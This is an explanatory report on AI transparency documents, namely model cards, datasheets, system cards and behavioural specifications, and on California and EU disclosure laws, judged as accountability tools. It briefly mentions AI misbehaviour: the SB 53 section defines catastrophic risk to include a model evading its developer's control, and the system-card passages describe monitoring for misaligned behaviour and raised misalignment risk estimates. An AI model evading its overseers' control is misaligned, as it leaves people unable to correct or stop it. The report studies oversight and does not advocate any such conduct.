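# Transparency documents for AI models, data and procedures, and their limits as accountability tools

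## Transparency documents, accountability and alignment decisions

Transparency documents are texts in which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish facts about their models, the data used to train them, the tests they ran and the procedures they followed. Publishing such facts is called informational transparency. A model is a program, such as the one behind a chatbot, that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data. Researchers proposed the first transparency documents around 2018 as short voluntary notes. Large developers now publish several kinds, some hundreds of pages long, and California and the European Union require some of this disclosure by law.

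Engineers and customers read these documents to learn what a model can do and where it fails. Many people also hope the documents will make developers accountable for their choices, including what a chatbot will and will not say. Competitors, investors and governments may influence those choices, so the documents' value for accountability depends largely on whether they disclose that influence.

### The kinds of document

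A datasheet explains why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) took the idea from the electronics industry, where even a capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wrote for dataset creators, who would have to think about their assumptions while filling in the sheet, and for people who later use the dataset to train a model. They did not intend the sheet to prove what a dataset contains.

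A model card gives a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. At the time, researchers were finding that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after the systems had gone into use. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues wanted cards to be one or two pages long and to give separate results for different groups of people. The intended readers included engineers and policymakers, as well as people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy.

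Models usually work as part of a larger system. A company might use similar image classifiers to flag harmful posts in one product and to recommend posts in another, and a card about the classifier would not explain how each product uses its output. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gave this as the reason for documenting a whole system, and the company's pilot explained to experts and ordinary users how Instagram ranks the posts in a feed. The term "system card" now refers to the long document that accompanies a major release and covers abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, and a reviewer on the forum LessWrong admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it.

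In a safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it will test for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do if a model reaches certain thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR itself, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the first example to September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) released its Responsible Scaling Policy. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had one. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for holding back a release. Anthropic still calls its framework voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making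 authority.

A behavioural specification is a published statement of how a model should behave. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and replaced with a much longer text in January 2026. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says the Spec is mainly for humans, including employees, users and policymakers, whereas *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) names Claude itself as the primary audience. Both companies treat their text as a target and concede that their models sometimes don't meet it.

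### Documentation, transparency and accountability

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) distinguishes documentation, which means keeping a record, from transparency, which means letting outsiders see it, because a company can hold complete internal files and publish none of them, or publish a card that omits details its staff have written down.

Late in 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the company had used the text in training. Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026. Before then, the text was already shaping a product on sale, but the public knew of it only through a leak.

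Publishing a document does not in itself let readers question the developer about it. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), compares two of Meta's model cards. The card for the language model LLaMA listed the sources of its training data with percentages, while the card for its successor, Llama 2, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. When a disclosure lacks detail, a reader cannot tell whether an executive decided to leave something out or whether something about the system explains the gap. To find out, someone has to be able to ask the developer, and the developer has to have a reason to answer.

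Many writers on AI use a definition of accountability from a 2007 study of the European Union, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

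Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly. His definition excludes explanations that an actor gives only when it chooses to, as well as announcements to the general public. Consequences must be possible, but they need not be fines. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, for example, lost her public image and her career because of bad publicity. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but a parliament can use the ombudsman's findings to put pressure on a minister. Bovens argues that transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

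Bovens also excludes consultation from accountability because it informs future decisions rather than examining past conduct. This distinction applies to behavioural specifications such as the Model Spec, which OpenAI calls "a transparency and accountability tool" because it invites public feedback and helps people tell a bug from intended behaviour. Under Bovens's definition, the feedback is consultation. A reporter who catches a model breaking the Spec comes closer to being a forum, though OpenAI's duty to answer the reporter is informal at best.

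Bovens had public authorities in mind, but most large AI developers are private companies, so later writers have adapted his account. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside the actor and the forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) looks at affected people who demand explanations or remedies themselves, and whose demands organisations may meet, negotiate, deflect or refuse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) attributes to Bovens's followers the view that transparency is necessary for accountability but does not amount to it. On this view, a record supports accountability when it helps someone give an account to a forum. *Accountability Capture* (2025) treats all kinds of record-keeping this way.

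### What an alignment decision is

Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as people intend. An alignment decision is an organisation's choice about the values, limits or behaviour that it trains or instructs a model to have. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, set out what goes into alignment and, beside it, what somebody in the organisation has to decide. In shortened form:

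| Part of the work | What goes in | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Comparisons and rankings of answers; example answers; data that AI systems generate | Who the annotators are; whether people or AI systems judge; the guidelines; how to settle disagreements |
| Assurance | Principles or constitutions; scoring guides; refusal policies; system prompts | Legal and ethical frameworks; benchmarks; documentation standards |
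| Governance | Definitions of risk and harm; feedback from people with a stake | Which risks come first; whom to include; contracts; accountability mechanisms |

A company can use human feedback to train a model that writes fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The company typically uses many such choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. As a result, the chatbot tends to do what the annotators rewarded.

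The company's choice of annotators and its instructions to them affect the product. Sarkar and Faik distinguish prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators act like a jury and check answers against a narrow set of principles, from descriptive ones, which leave more to the annotators' own judgement. If a user asks how much of a sleeping pill is safe, one annotator may prefer an answer that gives a number, and another may prefer one that sends the user to a pharmacist. Someone has to decide which preference to follow, and outsiders seldom learn how. The Anti-Defamation League, a US civil-rights group, complained to NTIA that it had little information about the decisions developers make in this kind of training.

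The company also writes principles that can be used to train models as well as guide staff. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including conversations and rankings of possible responses, which the company can use to train later versions. Rewording the principles could therefore change many training examples without any annotator editing them.

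General principles do not settle every case in which the chatbot should decline, so the company adds refusal rules. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and dwelling on the need for an ethical justification would violate the Spec. Another company could reasonably have made the opposite choice. Anthropic supplements Claude's constitution with more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and Askell and colleagues write that these may reflect commercial viability, legal constraints or reputation.

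A chatbot also receives a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, with each conversation. A company can change this prompt without retraining the model. Control is often divided, because a business that builds a product on someone else's model may write the system prompt while the developer controls the training.

Finally, the company decides which test results would be bad enough to hold the model back, and from whom. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its additional safeguards stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The company continues to make decisions after release. Anthropic added a changelog to the system card for its earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within two days, and according to one entry, the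 previous text had described the "initial version" of a set of safeguards.

### Pressure, and what a full account would contain

An institutional pressure is a demand from markets, owners, governments, professions or the organisation itself that bears on a decision. For example, customers may switch to a rival chatbot that refuses less, a large investor may tell managers that user numbers must double before the next funding round, or a ministry may refuse to sign a contract unless the model answers questions it now declines. Such pressures are not improper in themselves, and a law that requires chatbots to protect children is also a government pressure.

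Developers do acknowledge pressure in general terms. OpenAI's Model Spec opens with three goals, one of which is keeping the company's "license to operate". Askell and colleagues go further and write that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with "more caution, less commercial pressure", and that competition and limits on time and resources shape Anthropic's efforts. This is frank for a company document, but it isn't tied to any particular decision, so a reader cannot learn which rules would be different if Anthropic had fewer competitors. To fill such gaps, Sarkar and Faik propose "structural transparency", an analysis of the institutions and organisational decisions that shape alignment.

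To judge an alignment decision, a forum would want to know what the organisation decided, who made the decision, what evidence they used, which alternatives they rejected, and what pressure they were under.

Suppose a company's chatbot declines every question about doses of prescription medicines. Three weeks before a launch, the company loosens the rule so that the chatbot states standard doses and declines only if the user seems at risk of self-harm. Outsiders can easily establish what the company decided if it publishes a behavioural specification detailed enough to cover medicines. A published specification may not be that detailed. OpenAI, for example, says that its Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions.

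It is harder to learn from these documents who made a decision. If the head of product approved a change and the head of safety objected, a public document would more likely describe the approval process than record their positions. OpenAI, for example, writes that a broad set of people from different functions approves updates to its Model Spec.

The evidence was a test on 1,000 questions about doses, 950 harmless and 50 from simulated users at risk. Under the old rule, the chatbot had declined all of them. Under the new one, it answered 930 of the harmless questions, but also 4 of the 50 it should have declined. A system card could report both figures or only the favorable one. The company's safety framework would probably not apply, since bad advice about sleeping pills is much less severe than the risks it addresses, such as biological weapons.

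Staff had proposed keeping the old rule for users under 18 or waiting a month for a better way to detect risk. The company has no particular reason to mention either alternative in public. It was also under pressure, because a rival had announced a launch for the same week and its largest customer had complained about refusals. Those facts are recorded in e-mails and in the minutes of one meeting.

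Suppose instead that there was no rival and no complaint, and that the company's medical advisers had argued for a year that refusing to state a standard dose leaves patients guessing. The published rule and the test results could be identical. A regulator who had only those could not tell whether the company adopted the rule on its advisers' advice or to meet a launch date. If it was to meet a launch date, the regulator would want to ask why the company overruled its head of safety for that reason, and whether it will do so again.

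## What the documentation templates ask for

Developers who fill in a model card or datasheet have to explain several of their choices, such as why they picked one test over another. Neither template has a field for what customers, rivals or managers wanted. System cards and behavioural specifications have no shared template, so each company decides what to include, within any legal limits.

### Model cards

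Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine sections and expected developers to adapt them. The first, on model details, lists the model's developer, date, version, type and licence. Mitchell and colleagues thought readers could infer potential conflicts of interest from the developer's name, but they did not ask developers to declare any. They also said this section did not require companies to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques.

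In the section on intended use, the developer describes the uses and users it had in mind and warns against others. The section on factors covers whatever may change the model's performance, such as the groups of people it is used on, the camera or the lighting. A developer that knows a factor matters but has not tested it should explain why. In their sample card for a program that detects smiles, Mitchell and colleagues listed skin type as relevant but tested only age and gender, explaining that no public dataset of smiles had the labels they needed.

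The metrics section comes closest to asking about an alignment decision. Developers explain why they chose their measures and their decision threshold. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system whose operators want it to miss few people, while the people it watches want few false alarms. They recommend that developers publish all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized and why. A developer could answer that it kept misses low because the police force buying the system insisted. But it could instead cite normal practice in the field, and the template wouldn't prompt it to mention the police force.

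Two sections cover data. For the test data, the developer names the datasets and explains why it chose them. The explanation can be brief, as in the smile detector's card, which describes its dataset as "a basic proof-of-concept". Ideally the developer describes the training data in as much detail, but if the data are proprietary, Mitchell and colleagues accept basic facts about the groups represented. The results follow, broken down by group and by combinations of groups. In the smile detector's results, a high share of the older men the program marked as smiling were not smiling.

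The last two sections cover ethical considerations (such as sensitive data, likely harms and any review by an outside board) and remaining caveats. The company in the earlier medicine-dose example could complete all nine sections truthfully without mentioning its rival's launch or its largest customer's complaint.

### What a good card makes possible

A card that OpenAI (2026) published on 16 November 2026 shows how useful the format can be to the people who use a model. It documents a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Online platforms can recognise known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of catalogued material, but they need a classifier to estimate whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls OpenAI's card the first for any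 classifier of this kind.

Such a classifier typically gives each image a score, and the platform decides how high the score must be before a human reviewer looks at the image. To set that threshold, the platform needs to know, for each candidate value, the share of abuse images the classifier catches (recall) and the share of harmless images it flags by mistake (the false positive rate). The platform also has to estimate for itself how many images its reviewers can check and roughly how rare abuse images are among its uploads.

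In an example with invented numbers, a platform receives a million uploads a day, of which 100 show abuse. At the higher threshold, its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.02%. At the lower threshold, recall is 95% and the false positive rate is 0.2%.

| Per day (invented numbers) | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images caught | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
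| Harmless images flagged | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| Images for reviewers to check | about 280 | about 2,095 |
| Share of flagged images that show abuse | about 29% | about 4.5% |

If reviewers can check 500 images a day, the platform has to use the higher threshold or hire more people. The lower threshold would catch 15 more abuse images but require about 1,800 more reviews.

Precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse, depends heavily on how rare abuse is. If the developer had tested the same classifier, at the higher threshold, on 5,000 abuse images and 5,000 harmless ones, the classifier would have flagged 4,000 of the abuse images and about one of the harmless ones, for a precision above 99.9%. A platform that planned its staffing around that figure would have far too few reviewers. ROOST praises OpenAI for explaining in the card why precision on a test set can differ so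 much from precision on real traffic.

OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. The company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abuse images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be nearly twice as likely to be right. Results from early partners are harder to compare. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, while invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on a company's rules as well as on the classifier.

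The card's results differ sharply by race. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. An overall figure can hide a gap of this size. In the invented example, suppose 20 of the 100 abuse images showed Black children. If the classifier caught 61% of those and 85% of the rest, it would catch 12 and 68, and its overall recall would still be 80%. It would miss 8 of the 20 images of Black children but only 12 of the other 80.

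A platform that knows about the gap can add other checks, and critics can ask OpenAI to close it, as Rodriguez and colleagues do. They also want other vendors, which publish no such figures, to investigate their own classifiers. They have some stake in the format themselves. They include Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, and Camille François of ROOST, whose free reviewing software OpenAI connected to the classifier at launch. Still, the 61.3% figure comes from OpenAI, which has little reason to invent a result that embarrasses it.

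OpenAI's card includes a section on how the company selected the version to launch, which goes beyond the nine sections of the original template. None of the card's headings concerns commercial or legal pressure. Outsiders have described how such pressures affect whether companies publish a card at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that model cards became standard elsewhere because hundreds of competing models made openness a selling point, whereas a few vendors dominate child safety. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear criticism and even liability if they disclose what their systems miss.

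### Datasheets

Gebru and colleagues arranged their questions in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Companies train chatbots on datasets of human judgements, so many of the questions would help an outsider examine an alignment decision. Under collection, for example, the dataset's creators explain who gathered the data, how much crowdworkers earned and what any ethical review concluded.

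In the motivation group, the creators say who made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who funded it. Gebru and colleagues included these questions partly "to promote transparency about funding interests", and no other questions in either template address outside interests as directly. In the distribution group, the creators list restrictions that third parties have imposed on the data, as well as export controls and other regulatory limits. A single answer here can show both an outside demand and its effect, for instance if a licence prevents the creators from sharing some of the images.

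The funding entry is less informative. If a company that sells a companionship chatbot paid for a dataset in which annotators rate conversations, a completed datasheet would name the company. Readers would probably suspect that the company preferred ratings that reward long conversations, but they could not tell whether it had asked for such ratings or, if it had, whether the researchers had refused.

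Gebru and colleagues give a fuller account of pressure on the template. They tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies and found that the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section. The researchers therefore deleted the section and spread such questions across the others. After outside lawyers commented, they also replaced questions that explicitly asked about regulatory compliance with factual ones. Readers of the paper can see what changed, on whose advice, and what the earlier version contained, but the datasheet has no question that would prompt a similar account of the dataset.

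### Frontier system cards

Recent system cards contain far more evidence than a model card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, roughly in the card's order. It starts with a summary of training, then covers the tests that the company's safety framework requires, including tests for biological threats. It also covers METR's findings on the model's capabilities, an updated assessment of alignment risk, cyberattacks, safeguards, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, and the model's welfare.

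These cards sometimes give the reasons for a judgement. In the September 2026 card for the previous pair of models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It said that recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The summary attributes the conclusion only to "we", without naming who reached it.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, also from September 2026, reports that the company extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost". OpenAI presents this as an extra layer of protection and a source of information for improving the model. The passage doesn't state the size of the cost or mention a cheaper option, so a reader cannot judge how hard the choice was.

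In the first version of its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a Hacker News commenter quoted it, Anthropic said it had made Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, mainly because recent models can speed up their own development. It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and that users would not be able to see this safeguard working. The changelog entry about an "initial version" of some safeguards refers to this safeguard. In the revised card, Anthropic describes a safeguard that switches to one of its Opus models instead.

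A company worried about either runaway AI development or its rivals would restrict this kind of help. Anthropic gave the first concern as its reason and mentioned a rule that serves the second, but the quoted passage doesn't show how much each one mattered.

### Behavioural specifications

A behavioural specification is the most direct record of what a company decided about a model's conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority and then gives rules, often with sample conversations and short explanations. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI noted that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. This note links customer demand to a specific rule, but the change was still under consideration, and OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave the demand relative to other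 reasons.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude names its main authors and explains at least one major rejected option more clearly than most transparency documents do. That option was to train Claude only to conform to outside directives, without values of its own. Anthropic objects that a model trained this way would have no ethical grounding if it ever stopped conforming. The company also worries that training for obedience could have unwanted effects on the rest of the model's character.

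Anthropic also writes in the constitution that commercial success pays for its research and gives it influence over policy and industry norms, but it does not want Claude to value that success for its own sake. It wants Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm its behaviour could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people.

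That instruction openly makes a commercial interest part of a norm. If Claude declines a request partly because the answer could expose Anthropic to a lawsuit, it is following a published rule. But here, as in its remarks on competition, Anthropic does not identify a norm that it loosened to win customers or tightened after a complaint.

### The documents against the five questions

The table covers the two original templates, recent system cards and the two specifications. It describes the information each kind of document has fields for or typically contains, but not how fully developers fill in those fields.

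| Document | What was decided | By whom | On what evidence | Alternatives rejected | Under what pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card template | Intended uses, measures, thresholds | The developing organisation | Test results by group; test data | Other measures, with reasons | No field; the developer's name may hint at a conflict of interest |
| Datasheet template | Contents, processing, recommended uses | The team and the body it worked for | Sources, sampling, checks on the data | No direct question | Funders; legal and contractual restrictions |
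| Frontier system card | Safeguards and risk judgements | Usually "we" | Many tests, some by outsiders | Occasionally | Occasional remarks, such as on compute cost or competing models |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Rules and defaults, with examples | The company | Mostly reasons, few test results | Occasionally | Broad company goals; user demand in one note |
| Anthropic's constitution | Norms and the reasons for them | Named main authors | Mostly argument | Some, such as a model trained only to conform | Competition and commerce in general terms |

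Companies explain why they wanted a particular behaviour mainly in specifications, and publish most test results in other documents. Someone investigating the looser rule on medicine doses would need both kinds of document, because the rule would be in one and the four unsafe answers in the other.

Even when read together, the documents mainly help readers work out what to ask. Mozilla told NTIA that model cards and datasheets can give regulators a starting point for investigations.

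### Proposals for new fields

Many proposals to widen the templates add technical detail. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) would add a few security questions to the datasheet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would have creators record why they handled the data as they did. If they filled blank entries with the most common value, for example, the datasheet should explain why they did not delete the incomplete records instead. The same question about rejected alternatives would suit a refusal rule. A company could be asked why it did not keep the old rule for users under 18.

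*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists what developers should disclose about training with human feedback. The list includes how they selected and trained the people who judge answers, how they chose the examples, what kind of feedback they collected, and how they dealt with disagreement. It also includes audit results, the failures developers expect, and plans for detecting and correcting problems after release.

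With that information, an outsider could find out whether annotators disagreed about giving doses and whether the company averaged their views or sided with one group. The outsider still might not learn why the company wrote its instructions to favour one answer. If the sales department had asked for fewer refusals, the company could complete the whole list without mentioning the request.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) goes further in covering organisations. It is for systems that learn by pursuing a reward, such as a recommender that earns points whenever a user keeps watching. Designers would state what they want the system to optimise, which measures they use to oversee it, and which failures they know about, and would update the report as the system changed. The template's "institutional interface" section covers who else has an interest in the design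 or deployment, and what recourse people have.

Designers could record a pressure in that field if they answered it frankly. For a chatbot, they might write that the reward favours longer conversations, which benefit advertisers. But the advertisers would be their employer's customers, and the designers could truthfully list them as an interested party without adding that a manager had changed the reward at the advertisers' request. To capture that, the template would need fields for who requested each change and what the designers would have done otherwise.

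In 2026 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other organisations, published draft recommendations meant to help companies decide what to say about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. The draft was still open for comment in late September. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes the recommendations. Wallace works for the Partnership, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include it.

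Allison-Hope and Wallace rely on a principle from financial reporting called materiality. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. They therefore think companies should say more about where their real risks lie, how their strategy compares with their competitors', and who in management and on the board is responsible for managing risk. The last disclosure would help because system cards usually refer to those responsible only as "we".

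Allison-Hope and Wallace stress that what counts as material depends on the reader, and much of their work focuses on investors. In the medicine example, investors would want to hear about the largest customer's complaint if losing that customer would noticeably reduce revenue. They would have less reason to ask whether the complaint led the company to loosen its rule on doses, although that is what a patient or a health regulator would most want to know.

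## What disclosure laws require and how they have been applied

Laws now require developers of the largest models to publish some information. The European Union's AI Act has required documentation of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Two California laws, SB 53 on severe risks and AB 2013 on training data, took effect in January 2026.

| Law | Who must disclose | To the public | To authorities | Highest penalty |
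|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; a transparency report for each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | High-level summary of training data | Nothing | None of its own; $2,500 per violation under a general consumer law |
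| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Summary of training data | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents for the most powerful models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

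A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the decision to release a model, and internal governance to ensure that staff carry out the rest. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

None of the templates calls for so direct an explanation of why a company changed its mind. After a rival releases a model similar to its own, a company might respond by raising the threshold at which it would hold its model back. The law would require it to give a reason, and a false one could break the ban on materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the company could truthfully cite new test results and leave out the rival.

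Every covered developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

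Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These filings are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents in an annual report.

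The company in the medicine-dose example would have almost nothing to disclose under SB 53, because the law does not require developers to publish their refusal rules.

### Duties that reach the organisation

Most of these disclosures describe a model and its tests, but four of SB 53's duties concern the company itself.

| Duty | What someone outside could learn | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
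| Describe internal governance | How the company is supposed to decide, and perhaps which body does so | Who made a particular decision, on what evidence, and what they rejected |
| Justify changes to the framework | What changed and the company's stated reason | Rejected alternatives; any pressure the company leaves out |
| Summarise risks from internal use | For the state only: what the company found | Why it accepted the risk |
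| Protect whistleblowers | For the authorities: potentially the answers to all five questions | Anything unrelated to catastrophic risk or a breach of the law |

Whistleblowers could reveal far more than a published framework because they may have seen internal e-mails and minutes. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter.

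Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who is protected, for example by excluding contractors. "Illusion" is too strong, because an older California law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation. An engineer outside the safety team would be protected if she reported that her company had ignored its framework, but her protection would be weaker if she reported a danger that broke no rule.

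The change to the dosing rule in the medicine example would not qualify for a report to the Attorney General under SB 53. If the same pressure had led the company to loosen a safeguard against biological weapons, the head of safety might have been able to take the e-mails about the rival's launch to the Attorney General.

The Legislature's records on SB 53 show what legislators gave up and which groups objected, which is more than system cards usually disclose about a change to a safeguard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made assessments of internal use nonpublic. The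 document also names supporters of the bill, including Anthropic, and opponents, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

### Training data in California

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their own websites. The summary must cover the sources of the data, how the developers processed it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) traces how the bill became vaguer as it passed through the Legislature. After critics raised concerns about feasibility and trade secrets, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for the number of data points.

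The summaries that companies posted are correspondingly general. OpenAI listed publicly available data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information from users or "human trainers and researchers". Google covered all its generative AI services with one brief statement, though it acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. OpenAI's mention of human trainers is the part relevant to studying alignment decisions, but it does not explain what the company told those trainers to prefer.

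Shen and colleagues also found that companies have a reason to stay vague, since naming a copyrighted collection makes it easier for the owners to sue. The damages could far exceed the $2,500 per violation that the state can seek under its Unfair Competition Law, which it would have to use because AB 2013 has no enforcement clause. In a commentary on the statute, the Institute for Law & AI noted that the Attorney General had not yet issued guidance or begun enforcement.

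Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013 in court, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company argued that the state was taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak. It also argued that the law does not make clear how the information would help consumers, a point with which Shen and colleagues partly agree.

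### The EU's documentation duties

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data using a European Commission template. The template requires them to list the most important web domains they scraped, so these summaries should be more specific than most of the California statements. Providers must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the last two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

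In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. It includes a Model Documentation Form, on which each entry is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. In one of the entries for authorities, the provider describes its key design choices in training and explains why it made them. The Act itself requires this rationale, along with an account of what the model is designed to optimise, so companies that do not sign the Code must still provide both.

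A company could answer truthfully and still leave out commercial pressure, as it could in a model card. But the AI Office can ask follow-up questions, demand documents and evaluate the model, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. That makes the AI Office a forum in Bovens's sense. The public would probably not see the exchange, because the documentation is confidential.

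The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Code's chapter on safety, signatories also agree to assign responsibility for systemic risks within the company and to tell staff about its whistleblower policy.

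### "Trust but verify" and three gaps

The main argument for SB 53 is that governments know too little about advanced AI to write detailed rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but the public may suffer serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check what the companies say. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047.

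Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an advisory group member has joined OpenAI.

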